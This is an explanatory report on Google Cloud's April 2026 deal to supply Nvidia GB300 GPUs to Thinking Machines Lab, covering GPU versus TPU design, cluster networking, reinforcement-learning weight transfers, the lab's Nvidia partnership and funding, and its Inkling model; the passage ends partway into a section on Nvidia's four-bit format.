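# Why Google Cloud sold Nvidia GPUs, not its own TPUs, to Thinking Machines Lab

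## How AI labs buy computing power, and how GPUs differ from TPUs

Many of the companies that develop large AI models rent their chips from cloud providers, which fill data centres with computers and sell access to them over the internet. In April 2026 one of these providers, Google Cloud, agreed to supply computing power to a startup called Thinking Machines Lab, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Google Cloud inks AI infrastructure deal with Thinking Machines* (2026). The agreement centred on graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, although Google also designs and rents out its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU).

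### The three companies

Google Cloud, a division of Google's parent company Alphabet, rents out computers, storage and software. It is one of the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Google Cloud's revenue reached $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about double the year before, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

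Nvidia is a Californian chip designer. Its GPUs were originally designed to draw video-game images, and most AI developers now use them to train and run their models. Nvidia sells chips and complete racks mainly to cloud providers and server makers, so AI labs usually pay another company for Nvidia hardware.

Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer of OpenAI, founded Thinking Machines Lab in San Francisco in February 2025. The lab introduced its first commercial product, Tinker, that October. Tinker is a paid service that developers use to adapt existing AI models to their own purposes, and it launched with more than half a dozen models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines launches Tinker language model fine-tuning service* (2025). The lab also trains its own models and released one called Inkling in July 2026.

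### What a lab does with its chips

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training is the search for good parameter values. The computer runs examples through the model (the forward pass), calculates how each parameter contributed to the errors (the backward pass), and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. It repeats these steps many times. The first and usually largest round of training, called pre-training, uses text and other data in bulk.

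Inference means running a finished model to answer questions, without changing its parameters. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular task, and it needs far less data than pre-training. Tinker keeps the cost of fine-tuning down by training a small add-on and attaching it to the model. It adapts open-weight models, which anyone can run by downloading their parameters.

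Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the computer adjusts the model's parameters to make better answers more likely. RL is awkward for hardware because it alternates between inference and training. Google's engineers now treat these jobs as different enough to need different chips. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes one design for pre-training and another for RL and serving users.

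*Inkling* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab's model of the same name has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for any one token (a word fragment, or a comparable piece of image or sound). The lab pre-trained it on 45 trillion tokens. At two bytes per parameter, the model fills nearly two terabytes of memory. Nvidia lists 20 terabytes of GPU memory for a rack of 72 of its recent GPUs, or about 280 gigabytes each, so holding the model takes seven or eight GPUs. Training takes several times more memory, since the chips must also store pending adjustments to the parameters.

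The arithmetic is the larger obstacle. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per active parameter per token, which for Inkling's pre-training gives

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

A current Nvidia GPU can do perhaps 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual precision, and in practice a training run might get 40% of that. At that rate, one GPU would need about 350 years to finish the run, a thousand would need about four months, and four thousand about one month. This rough estimate leaves out the experiments before a big run, the RL after it, and the chips that serve customers meanwhile, but it explains why a frontier lab (a company that trains or means to train models near the limit of current ability) plans for thousands of chips.

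Those chips also have to work together. Google's *Scale JAX training across multiple GPUs* teaches beginners the simplest arrangement, in which each chip holds a copy of the model and processes a different slice of the data. The chips then combine their adjustments to the model before the next step. A model too big for one chip also has to be split across several, which exchange intermediate results within every step. If the links between chips are slow, thousands of expensive chips sit idle waiting for data. A lab therefore can't easily build a training cluster from small batches of chips in different places, which affects how it buys computing power.

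### Ways of buying compute

The industry calls computing power "compute" when treating it as a commodity. A lab can get it in roughly four ways, and large labs use a mix of them.

The simplest way to buy computing power is to rent it by the hour, either from a hyperscaler or from a neocloud, a newer company such as CoreWeave that mainly rents out AI chips. The customer can stop at any time, which suits experiments and short jobs. But the hourly price is high, and the provider doesn't guarantee that several thousand linked chips will be available when the lab needs them.

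A multi-year reservation avoids this problem. The provider sets aside a stated amount of hardware, usually at a lower hourly price, and continues to own, house and repair it. In return, the customer gives up the right to leave before the term ends.

A lab with very large needs can lease a whole data centre, with or without chips, typically for a decade or longer. The lab gains control over the site's layout and security but takes on more of the work of running it. People measure deals of this size in electrical power. A gigawatt of compute means a data centre full of chips that together draw a gigawatt, and it costs roughly $50 billion to build, according to industry estimates from early 2026.

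Finally, a lab can buy the hardware outright. This may well be the cheapest option over a chip's life if the chip is always in use. But the lab must pay upfront, have a building with enough power and cooling, and bear the loss when a better chip appears two years later. That is a lot for a young lab that still depends on investors' money.

Suppose a lab reserves 10,000 GPUs for four years at $3 per GPU per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the lab owes about $263 million a year, or $1.05 billion in all. That promise is its compute commitment. If the contract is take-or-pay, the lab pays for the reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. If it uses only 6,000 of the GPUs in the first year, it still owes the full $263 million, so each GPU-hour it uses effectively costs $5 instead of $3.

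The provider counts the same contract as backlog, which is revenue that customers have contracted to pay but the provider has not yet earned. Signing the contract adds $1.05 billion to the backlog. After a year, $263 million of that has become revenue and about $788 million remains. Cloud companies report backlog to investors alongside their sales, as Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). However, collecting this revenue depends on customers being able to pay. If the invented lab runs out of money in its third year, the provider may never collect the rest.

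### How the two chips multiply matrices

Almost all the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns each takes about 550 billion multiplications and about as many additions. Chips do this arithmetic much faster than they can fetch the numbers from memory, so a well-designed chip uses each number many times after fetching it.

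Google designed the TPU to address this problem. At its centre is a systolic array, a grid of small units that multiply and add, 256 by 256 in recent versions. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* explains that the chip first loads the model's parameters into the grid and then streams data through it. Each unit multiplies the incoming number by its stored parameter, adds the product to a running total from its neighbour, and passes the total on. The finished sums come out at the far side without the chip going back to memory along the way.

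Google Cloud describes a GPU as containing thousands of general-purpose arithmetic units, each of which has to read its inputs from nearby storage and write its results back for every calculation. That is accurate for older GPUs, but it makes the comparison too favourable to the TPU because it omits Tensor Cores, the matrix multiplication units in every recent Nvidia data-centre chip. According to Nvidia's *Matrix Multiply Accelerators*, the H100, from the generation before Blackwell, performs more than 1,000 trillion operations a second on its Tensor Cores and roughly 200 trillion on its ordinary units. To multiply matrices, the GPU divides the result into tiles, for example of 256 by 128 numbers, and assigns each tile to a group of threads, which load the inputs they need and reuse them across the tile.

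So the two designs have converged. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026), a set of notes on a textbook chapter, includes the heading "Why GPUs Look Like TPUs Now". Both also waste computation when a matrix does not fit the hardware's block size. Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives an example in which a matrix 0.39% too large for its tiles makes the GPU do one and a half times as much arithmetic. The TPU's grid likewise reaches full speed only when every cell has real work to do, as SemiAnalysis' *Matrix Multiply Unit* notes.

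GPUs and TPUs still differ in how they control computation. In a GPU, every thread can follow its own path through a program. In a TPU, one small control unit directs thousands of arithmetic units in lockstep. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, attributes much of the chip's efficiency to this arrangement. But it also makes TPUs worse than GPUs at calculations whose next step depends on the data. This may hardly matter to a lab that runs standard models at scale, but it matters more to researchers who keep trying unusual ones.

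### How the chips are linked

AI clusters use two kinds of network. Very fast links connect a limited group of chips so closely that they work almost as one machine. A slower network, usually Ethernet or a similar technology called InfiniBand, connects the groups.

Nvidia groups closely connected GPUs in a rack. In its GB300 NVL72 system, 72 GPUs connect through switches, so any GPU can send data directly to any other. Google groups its TPUs in pods. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists 9,216 chips in a pod of Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, as many as in 128 of these Nvidia racks. Customers rent a slice of a pod or the whole pod.

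Google can build pods of this size because it connects each chip only to its six nearest neighbours, in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap round to the opposite side. (Several other TPU generations, with smaller pods, use a flat grid and four neighbours.) The number of links per chip stays the same however large the grid becomes, so the wiring stays cheap. With Nvidia's method, every added GPU has to reach all the others, so larger groups need more switching.

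The grid's drawback is that data for a far-off chip must pass through the chips in between. In a grid of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, the longest trip covers half the length of each side, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. This has little effect on ordinary training, where most traffic runs between neighbours. It is a bigger problem for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network that may sit on any chip. Inkling and many other recent models are of this type. Gupta and Mugazambi give this as the reason for abandoning the grid in Google's newest chip for serving and RL, where a different layout cuts the longest trip from 16 hops to seven.

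Nvidia's customers join racks over the slower network into clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs, so the gap between 9,216 and 72 doesn't measure how much better TPUs are for big jobs. Buck describes clusters of this size on Google's own cloud in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI*. The larger pod helps to the extent that a job's traffic would otherwise have to leave the rack, which depends on the model and how its engineers divide it up.

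### The software

Most AI researchers write their programs in a framework, a library of ready-made operations for building and training models, and other software translates those programs into instructions for the chip. The most widely used framework is PyTorch, which Meta created. On Nvidia hardware, PyTorch relies on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs. When a PyTorch program multiplies two matrices, it calls a CUDA library that picks a suitable tile size and runs a routine that Nvidia's engineers have tuned.

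Programmers usually write for TPUs in JAX, a framework from Google. A compiler called XLA takes the whole calculation, rearranges it and produces instructions for the chip. The resulting programs can be very efficient, but programmers have to work somewhat differently than in PyTorch, which usually runs each line as soon as the computer reaches it.

The divide is now less sharp. JAX also runs on GPUs, and in April 2026 Gupta and Mugazambi announced a preview of PyTorch running natively on TPUs, including line-by-line execution. Google now promotes this software, TorchTPU, as a way to move existing code to TPUs without changing it. That is more realistic for standard operations than for a lab's custom work. Labs that want more speed write their own low-level routines, called kernels, and a kernel written in CUDA does not run on a TPU. Someone has to rewrite it, for instance in Google's kernel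 language Pallas, and then test it. How much work a move takes therefore depends less on which framework a lab uses than on how much of this hand-tuned code it has.

Thinking Machines Lab has unusually close ties to PyTorch. In November 2025 it hired Soumith Chintala, one of PyTorch's co-creators, from Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025).

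### Who sells them

A lab can rent Nvidia's GPUs from every hyperscaler and most neoclouds, or buy them for its own data center. If one provider raises its price or runs short, the lab can move its software to another fairly easily.

For most of the TPU's history, customers could rent it only through Google's cloud. In 2026, Google also began installing TPU systems in customers' own data centres and supplying them through other companies, including Oracle, as Haranas reported in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (2026). Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said in October 2026 that TPUs had more than 100 significant customers. The market is still much narrower than Nvidia's, so a lab that builds its software around TPUs has fewer competing sellers to bargain with.

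## The April 2026 contract between Google Cloud and Thinking Machines Lab

Google Cloud rents out both Nvidia GPUs and its own TPUs, but the only AI chips it named when announcing its agreement with Thinking Machines Lab were Nvidia's.

### The known and unknown terms

Google Cloud (2026) announced the agreement on 22 April 2026, during its Cloud Next conference in Las Vegas. The agreement gives the lab more computing capacity, including access to A4X Max machines, which Google builds on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 racks. Google said the lab would use them for research, developing its platform and training frontier models, and called it one of the first Google Cloud customers on this hardware. Buck, a vice president at Nvidia, wrote that the lab was using the same machines to expand Tinker.

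Google did not give a price. The reported figure comes from TechCrunch's *Google deepens Thinking Machines Lab ties with new multi-billion-dollar deal* (2026), which cited an unnamed source "familiar with the matter" who valued the deal in the single-digit billions of dollars. Together with "multi-billion-dollar" in the headline, that implies a range of about $2 billion to just under $10 billion. Three months later, Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) still used "reportedly" when describing the multibillion-dollar deal, although Google had confirmed that an agreement existed.

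TechCrunch also reported that the agreement is not exclusive. In September 2026 the lab signed an annual agreement worth $65 million with the neocloud Crusoe, which will run Inkling and some other models for it, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe подписала соглашение с Thinking Machines Lab на $65 млн* (2026).

Neither company has disclosed how long the agreement lasts, how many GPUs Google will supply, or how much the lab must pay if it uses less than it reserved. The reported value could be a firm compute commitment or an estimate of what the lab will spend if all goes well. It could also cover a large cluster for two years or a much smaller one for six. Outsiders therefore can't work out what the lab pays per GPU-hour or whether Google gave it a discount.

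Sources disagree about whether this was the lab's first cloud contract. TechCrunch called it the lab's first deal with a cloud provider, but Google said the two companies began working together in 2025. TechCrunch's July 2025 article *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab is worth $12B in seed round* supports Google's account, reporting that the lab had already made a deal with Google Cloud to power its models. The 2025 arrangement was probably much smaller, and the April agreement was probably the first of this size, but nobody has published the earlier terms.

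The April agreement looks more like a larger order for hardware the lab already knew than a fresh choice between GPUs and TPUs. By then the lab had been a Google customer for at least nine months and had tested A4X Max. It had probably also begun training its Inkling model on this type of hardware. When the model was released in July, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the lab had developed it in less than nine months and trained it on GB300 NVL72 systems, though these may not all have been Google's.

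### From four GPUs to 72

The system is built from A4X Max machines, each with four of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs and two Grace CPUs, which run the operating system and feed data to the GPUs. In its documentation, Google Cloud lists 1,116 gigabytes of GPU memory, 960 gigabytes of ordinary memory and about 12.9 terabytes of solid-state storage for each machine.

Google's announcement calls these machines virtual machines (VMs). A VM is normally a partition of a physical server, and software called a hypervisor keeps it separate from other customers' partitions. But Google Cloud offers A4X Max only as "bare metal", without the hypervisor, so the lab's programs have direct access to the server's processors and memory.

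Eighteen of these machines make up one GB300 NVL72 rack, in which Nvidia's fast NVLink connection joins all 72 GPUs. Nvidia's specification lists 37 terabytes of "fast memory" for the rack, made up of 20 terabytes of GPU memory and 17 terabytes attached to the CPUs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) recommends eight GPUs of this type for running one full-precision copy of the lab's model, so a rack has room for nine copies.

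Published accounts disagree about how fast data can move inside the rack. SiliconANGLE gave the total as 130 terabits per second, while Nvidia lists 130 terabytes, which is eight times as much. Nvidia's figure is the right one. Each GPU has 18 NVLink connections of 100 gigabytes per second, according to the hardware news site Wccftech, which makes 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU and

72 × 1.8 = 129.6 terabytes per second

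for the rack. This total counts traffic in both directions. A GPU can therefore send at most 0.9 terabytes per second while receiving at the same rate, and that lower number is the one to use when working out how long a copy takes.

### From one rack to thousands of GPUs

Data leaving the rack travels more slowly. Each GPU has a network card that can carry 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second, about a ninth of what the GPU can send over NVLink. The cards use RoCE (remote direct memory access over converged Ethernet), in which one card reads data directly from a GPU's memory and the card at the other end writes it into another GPU's memory, without involving the CPUs on either side.

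Google arranges these connections in a rail-aligned layout. The first GPU in every machine connects to one set of switches, the second GPU in every machine to another set, and so on for all four GPUs. Each of these separate networks is called a rail. In a simpler network, all four GPUs in a machine would connect to the same nearby switch. Google splits each card's capacity between two rails of 400 gigabits per second, so the four cards in a machine use eight rails.

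This suits the way labs usually divide up a model. GPUs in the same position on different machines often hold the same slice of the model, so they have to combine their adjustments after every step. Because these GPUs share a rail, the data passes through few switches. If GPU one needs to send data to GPU three in a different rack, the software can first send it over NVLink to a GPU three in GPU one's rack, then along that GPU's rail.

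Jupiter is Google's network for connecting machines across a data centre. When Google launched A4X Max in October 2025, Google Cloud's head of AI infrastructure wrote in *Expanding our NVIDIA partnership* (Lohmeyer, 2025) that Jupiter could join these racks into "non-blocking" clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs. In a non-blocking network, every machine can send at full speed at once without overloading the switches in the middle. According to Lohmeyer, each A4X Max system also has twice the network bandwidth of its predecessor, A4X, which uses Nvidia's slightly older GB200 chips.

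Each machine has two more network cards, from Google's Titanium line, with a combined bandwidth of 400 gigabits per second. They handle storage, management and internet traffic, so loading a file does not slow communication between the GPUs.

### Why reinforcement learning copies weights

Google said Jupiter enables the "near-instantaneous weight transfers" that the lab's RL requires. Weights are the model's parameters, and labs need to move them because of how they organise RL.

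Generating answers and learning from them make different demands on a GPU. A model generates an answer one token at a time, and the GPU spends much of that time fetching weights from memory. During training, the GPU can process all the tokens of a finished answer together. Labs therefore often give the two jobs to separate groups of machines, each with its own copy of the model. The work then goes round in a cycle:

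1. The generating machines use the current weights to write many answers to a set of problems.
2. A program, another model or a person scores the answers.
3. The training machines adjust their copy of the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.
4. The training machines send the new weights to the generating machines, and the cycle starts again.

If the fourth step is slow, the lab must either pay for generating machines that sit idle or keep them writing with the old weights, so that the training machines learn from an outdated model's answers. Some delay is tolerable, and engineers can correct for part of the mismatch mathematically. But the further the two versions drift apart, the less useful the old answers are for improving the new model. An RL run may repeat this cycle thousands of times, so even short delays add up.

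### How long a copy takes

Inkling makes a convenient example. At two bytes for each of its 975 billion parameters, the weights come to 1.95 terabytes.

If a copy of the model used for generation is spread over eight GPUs in two A4X Max machines, updating it requires sending each GPU an eighth of the weights, or about 244 gigabytes. If the training machines are in another rack, the data arrives through the GPUs' network cards at 100 gigabytes per second per GPU, so the transfer takes at least 2.4 seconds. Within the same rack, NVLink is nine times as fast.

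| Route into the eight GPUs | Combined one-way bandwidth | Ideal time for 1.95 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, within one rack | 7.2 terabytes per second | 0.27 seconds |
| GPU network cards, between racks | 0.8 terabytes per second | 2.4 seconds |
| Titanium cards, the route to storage | 0.1 terabytes per second | 19.5 seconds |

If a cycle otherwise takes one minute and the generating machines wait for each update, copying the weights over the GPU network adds 4% to the cycle. Sending them through ordinary storage would add at least a third, and probably more, because the training machines would first have to write the file. A lab doing RL on large models therefore cares about the network between its GPUs as well as the GPUs themselves.

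Real transfers take longer than these ideal times. The training machines usually split the model differently from the generating machines, so the software has to rearrange the weights during the transfer. Eight GPUs have about 2.2 terabytes of memory in total, too little to hold the old and new weights together. Unless the lab uses more GPUs, it has to overwrite the old weights and pause generation while it does so.

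The update time also depends on the number of copies. One training rack can send 7.2 terabytes per second through its 72 network cards, just enough to update a full rack of nine generating copies in 2.4 seconds. At that rate, updating ten such racks would take about 24 seconds at best. The lab can shorten this by having several training racks each send part of the model, or by having the generating machines pass the weights to one another. Both methods need a network that stays fast when many machines send at once.

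A lab can also send less data by compressing the model. Thinking Machines Lab publishes a compressed version of Inkling that needs about 600 gigabytes of memory and runs on four GPUs. Copying that much over the GPU network would take about 1.5 seconds. But the lab would then generate answers with slightly different numbers from those it trains, which brings back some of the mismatch between the two copies.

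By these figures, "near-instantaneous" is a fair description if it means a few seconds. But it isn't clear that Google deserves much of the credit. Nvidia designed both NVLink and the GPU network cards, and another cloud provider with the same racks could reach the same ideal times. Google adds the network between the racks, and Google's announcement doesn't include measurements of how close that network comes to the ideal.

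### What Tinker demands of the system

TechCrunch connected Google's remark about RL with Tinker. But most Tinker jobs shouldn't need anything like a 1.95-terabyte copy, because Tinker trains only a small add-on, by a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Take a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which has about 67 million parameters. LoRA adds two thin matrices, one with 8,192 rows and 32 columns and the other with 32 rows and 8,192 columns, in a typical setting. Together they have

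2 × 8,192 × 32 = 524,288 parameters,

or 0.8% of the original number. If the same proportion held for all of Inkling, an update would come to about 15 gigabytes and could reach eight GPUs in a fiftieth of a second. Fast transfers of full weights are therefore more useful for the lab's own models than for its customers' fine-tuning jobs.

Tinker is hard to run for other reasons too. A customer's program runs on the customer's own computer and sends Tinker commands, such as to process a batch of examples, update the add-on or generate answers. The lab has to find GPUs for each command, and commands arrive from many customers at irregular times. Some are for training and others for inference, and they may involve different base models. Several customers can share one copy of a base model, each with a separate add-on, but the lab has to track which add-on belongs to which customer. It also has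 to save each customer's progress in case a machine fails.

Google's bundled services handle much of this routine work. One of these, Google Kubernetes Engine, is a managed version of Kubernetes, open-source software that starts programs across many machines, monitors them and restarts those that stop. Lohmeyer explained that on A4X Max it can also place a program where the GPU has the best available connection to a network card.

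Cluster Director sets up the cluster, accounts for rack boundaries when placing jobs, checks for unusually slow machines and helps jobs recover from faults. Faults are normal at this scale. If each machine failed once every three years on average, a cluster of 1,000 machines, with 4,000 GPUs, would average nearly one failure a day. All the GPUs in a training job have to finish a step before the next can begin, so one slow machine can hold up the rest. Myle Ott, a founding researcher at the lab, said automatic repairs through Cluster Director were among the things that let the lab concentrate on Tinker and RL.

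The lab uses several systems for data, including Cloud Storage for large files such as training data and saved models. Google says the lab also uses Spanner, a database, for "transactional metadata", meaning records about the files and jobs. A transaction is a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. Google did not describe the lab's records, but one likely use is saving a customer's add-on. The weights would go into Cloud Storage, and Spanner would record the owner, the base model and the file's location. If a machine failed halfway through, the record would still point to the last complete version.

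The remaining problem is that machines read the same large files repeatedly. A single A4X Max machine would need at least 39 seconds to read Inkling's weights through its Titanium cards, and hundreds of machines doing so at once could overload the storage system. Google's Anywhere Cache reduces that load by keeping copies of frequently read data close to the machines. The lab has also built its own cache on the machines, whose solid-state drives could each hold six copies of Inkling. Once a model is on the local drive, the lab can start another copy without rereading it from central storage.

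These services may help explain why the lab stayed with Google, and they would make leaving somewhat harder. Other clouds also offer Kubernetes, but Spanner is Google's own product, so the lab would have to replace it if it left. The services don't explain the choice of GPUs, because Google also offers Kubernetes Engine, Spanner and Cloud Storage to its TPU customers.

### The claim of doubled speed

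Google reported in the announcement that training and serving speeds doubled in Thinking Machines Lab's early tests of A4X Max, compared with "prior generation GPUs". This is the announcement's only performance figure, as Ott's statement mentions "record speed" without giving a number. TechCrunch then described the doubling as something the GB300 systems offer in general, although Google had reported only one customer's early tests.

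Google did not name the earlier GPUs, and what the claim means depends heavily on which they were. The most recent candidate is the GB200. According to Nvidia's specifications, a GB200 rack has the same memory bandwidth and NVLink bandwidth as a GB300 rack, and the same peak speed in the 16-bit and 8-bit formats common in training. The GB300 rack has about 1.5 times the memory and 1.5 times the speed in a 4-bit format. Nvidia also claims it is twice as fast at attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to the others. With these improvements and the faster network, some jobs might run twice as fast, particularly when a deployed model processes long documents, but a general doubling of training speed would be surprising.

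The comparison makes more sense with the H100 or H200, from the Hopper generation before Blackwell. The GB300's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about two and a half times theirs, so a doubling in practice would be a good but ordinary result. It would also be well below the fourfold gain in training and serving that Lohmeyer claimed for A4X Max over Google's H100 machines. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud launches first Blackwell AI GPU-powered instances* reported that Google had made the same fourfold claim about training for the older A4X. If both claims used the same measure, the newer machine would train no faster than the one it replaced. More likely they are round figures from different tests, which is a reason not to rely on either.

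Hopper is the more plausible baseline, but the claim would still be hard to use because Google did not identify the model, the number format or the number of GPUs in the tests. Google also did not compare costs. If a GB300 costs twice as much per hour as the older chip, a lab that doubles its speed finishes sooner but saves no money. The lab compared one Nvidia system with another, so the result does not show whether TPUs would have been faster or cheaper for the same work.

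## Thinking Machines Lab's ties to Nvidia

Six weeks before the Google announcement, Thinking Machines Lab had agreed to use far more Nvidia hardware than the money in the Google contract could buy. Nvidia also owns part of the lab, which now trains its models in a number format Nvidia designed for its own chips.

### The gigawatt partnership

Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced a multi-year partnership with Nvidia on 10 March 2026. The companies plan to deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, which the lab will use to train frontier models and run its products. Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, combines Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs. The companies are aiming for deployment in early 2027 but gave no date for reaching the full gigawatt.

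A gigawatt is roughly the power that 750,000 homes use, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026). The companies did not say how many GPUs they expect to run on it. If each GPU takes about three kilowatts, counting its share of the CPUs, network and cooling, the answer is

1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 3 kilowatts ≈ 330,000 GPUs.

Three kilowatts is a rough assumption, but the scale is clear. By the estimate given earlier, 4,000 current GPUs could pre-train a model like Inkling in about a month.

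Nvidia also made what the companies called a "significant investment" in the lab. They declined to disclose the size of the stake, according to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal*. Nvidia had already invested in the lab in 2025. It isn't known whether Nvidia paid for the new stake all at once or will pay in stages as the lab installs the machines.

Murati said in the announcement that Nvidia's technology was "the foundation on which the entire field is built". That is an exaggeration, since Google trains its own models on TPUs, but it leaves little doubt that the lab preferred Nvidia's chips.

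The partnership also includes designing training and serving systems for Nvidia's chips. A serving system is usually software that receives users' requests and divides the work of answering them among GPUs. Nvidia already has one, called Dynamo. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia makes ‘significant’ investment in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines* (2026) pointed out that the companies did not specify whether they would develop software or hardware.

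*Inkling NVFP4*, a guide Nvidia later published for running Inkling on Dynamo, gives an idea of the choices such work involves. It compares two ways of using eight GB300 GPUs. In one, all eight both read prompts and write answers. In the other, four read and four write. Nvidia replayed 3,541 requests and got 192 tokens per second from each GPU when all eight did both jobs, but only 144 when it split the jobs. Reading took only about 5% of the GPUs' time on these requests, so setting aside half the GPUs for it was wasteful. The guide does not mention the partnership, and Nvidia may have given Inkling only the help it gives other popular open-weight models.

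### What a gigawatt costs and who might own it

The figure of about $50 billion for building a gigawatt of compute matches a 2025 estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. GPUs account for about two-thirds of that, according to SiliconANGLE, or

$50 billion × 2/3 ≈ $33 billion.

Most of this would reach Nvidia as revenue, and the rest would pay for the building, power supply, cooling and other equipment. Nvidia also sells CPUs, switches and network cards, so its total could be higher. Huang made the estimate well before anyone could install Vera Rubin systems at this scale, so it is only a rough guide to their cost.

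Published accounts differ on what the lab promised. The joint announcement uses the word "deploy". Axios wrote that the lab had "committed to use" a gigawatt, and SiliconANGLE wrote that it would "purchase" the hardware. The announcement does not support "purchase", because a lab can deploy machines that it rents. A lab whose only disclosed funding was a $2 billion seed round would also have struggled to buy $33 billion of GPUs.

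More likely, a cloud provider or data-centre company will buy most of the systems and rent them to the lab for several years. The owner would then pay the $50 billion and recover it gradually through the lab's rent. But the companies have not named an owner, a host or a site. Nor have they published the price, the length of the commitment or what happens if the lab cannot use the full gigawatt.

Google Cloud could host the gigawatt, since it already runs Nvidia racks for the lab. However, the only Nvidia machines Google named in its April announcement were built on GB300. The contract also looks too small. To recover $50 billion over five years, an owner would have to charge $10 billion a year before electricity, interest and profit, and the whole Google contract is reportedly worth less than $10 billion. Google might still host part of the gigawatt or sign a second contract for it. But on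 the published evidence, the April contract looks more like a way to get Blackwell machines while the lab waits for Vera Rubin.

### The lab's funding

In July 2025 the lab disclosed that it had raised about $2 billion in a seed round, a startup's first major sale of shares. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and the other investors included Nvidia, AMD, Accel and Cisco, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's report *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026). The round valued the lab at $12 billion including the new money, so the investors received about a sixth of the company. AMD competes with Nvidia in GPUs, but its investment has not led to any announced order comparable to Nvidia's.

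The lab later sought a much higher valuation. Talks at about $50 billion broke down, according to DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, a short item labeled as AI-written. The item would be weak evidence alone, but it is consistent with Fortune's *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (2026), a Bloomberg story from July that still gave the valuation as $12 billion. Nvidia's investment in March therefore did not produce a new public valuation.

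In September 2026, the first version of The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the lab was seeking at least $1 billion in another funding round, at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new investment. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, explained that The Information then raised the amount to between $5 billion and $6 billion and added that Nvidia would supply about half. Many other outlets had already repeated the lower figure and did not correct it.

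If the lab sold $5 billion of new shares at that valuation, it would be worth $45 billion afterwards, and the new shares would make up 11% of it. Nvidia's half would be 5% to 6% of the lab, on top of what it already owns.

According to Dina, the updated figures came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had described the round to its own investors. As an existing shareholder, the firm was well placed to know about the talks, but it also benefits from a high valuation. The lab had not announced anything.

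The lab's $5 billion round had probably not closed by early November. A DoNews headline implied that the lab had already raised the money, but the article said it had launched the round on 5 November. A day later 凤凰网, citing Business Insider, reported that the lab was still negotiating the round, with Accel as the lead investor. Стаценко (2026), in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, also wrote that the lab was preparing to raise the money. None of the three reported that the round had closed, and no closing seems to have been announced since.

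Investors are also judging a team that has changed a lot. Axios reported in March that the lab had grown from about 30 employees to 120 in a year, but had lost co-founders to Meta and OpenAI. By November a third of the team had left, according to Стаценко.

### Inkling and the chips it runs on

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, its first open-weight model, on 15 July 2026. Inkling accepts text, images and audio and produces text. The lab acknowledged that stronger models existed and presented Inkling as a good base for customers to adapt. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix problems in real software, Inkling solved 77.6% of the tasks, compared with 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

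When NVIDIA congratulated the lab, it confirmed that Inkling was trained on GB300 NVL72 racks. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) names the same system for a smaller model with 276 billion parameters, which the lab released two weeks later.

Running the finished model also takes a lot of hardware. In each of Inkling's mixture-of-experts layers, a token passes through only six of 256 experts, plus two that every token uses. This keeps the arithmetic manageable, but the GPUs still have to hold all the experts in memory because the next token may need different ones. Memory therefore sets the minimum number of GPUs. Thinking Machines Lab lists these configurations in the model card:

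| Version of Inkling | Memory needed | Blackwell Ultra (B300) GPUs | Older H200 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 terabytes | 8 | 16 |
| Four-bit (NVFP4) | 600 gigabytes | 4 | 8 |

Every GPU on the list comes from Nvidia, so a customer who follows the lab's instructions will use Nvidia hardware. The lab's licence does allow anyone to adapt the weights to other chips.

### Nvidia's four-bit format

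NVFP4 is Nvidia's way of storing and multiplying numbers using four bits each. The 16 possible codes represent zero and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, according to *FP4 at Scale* (2026), an explainer on Nvidia's research.

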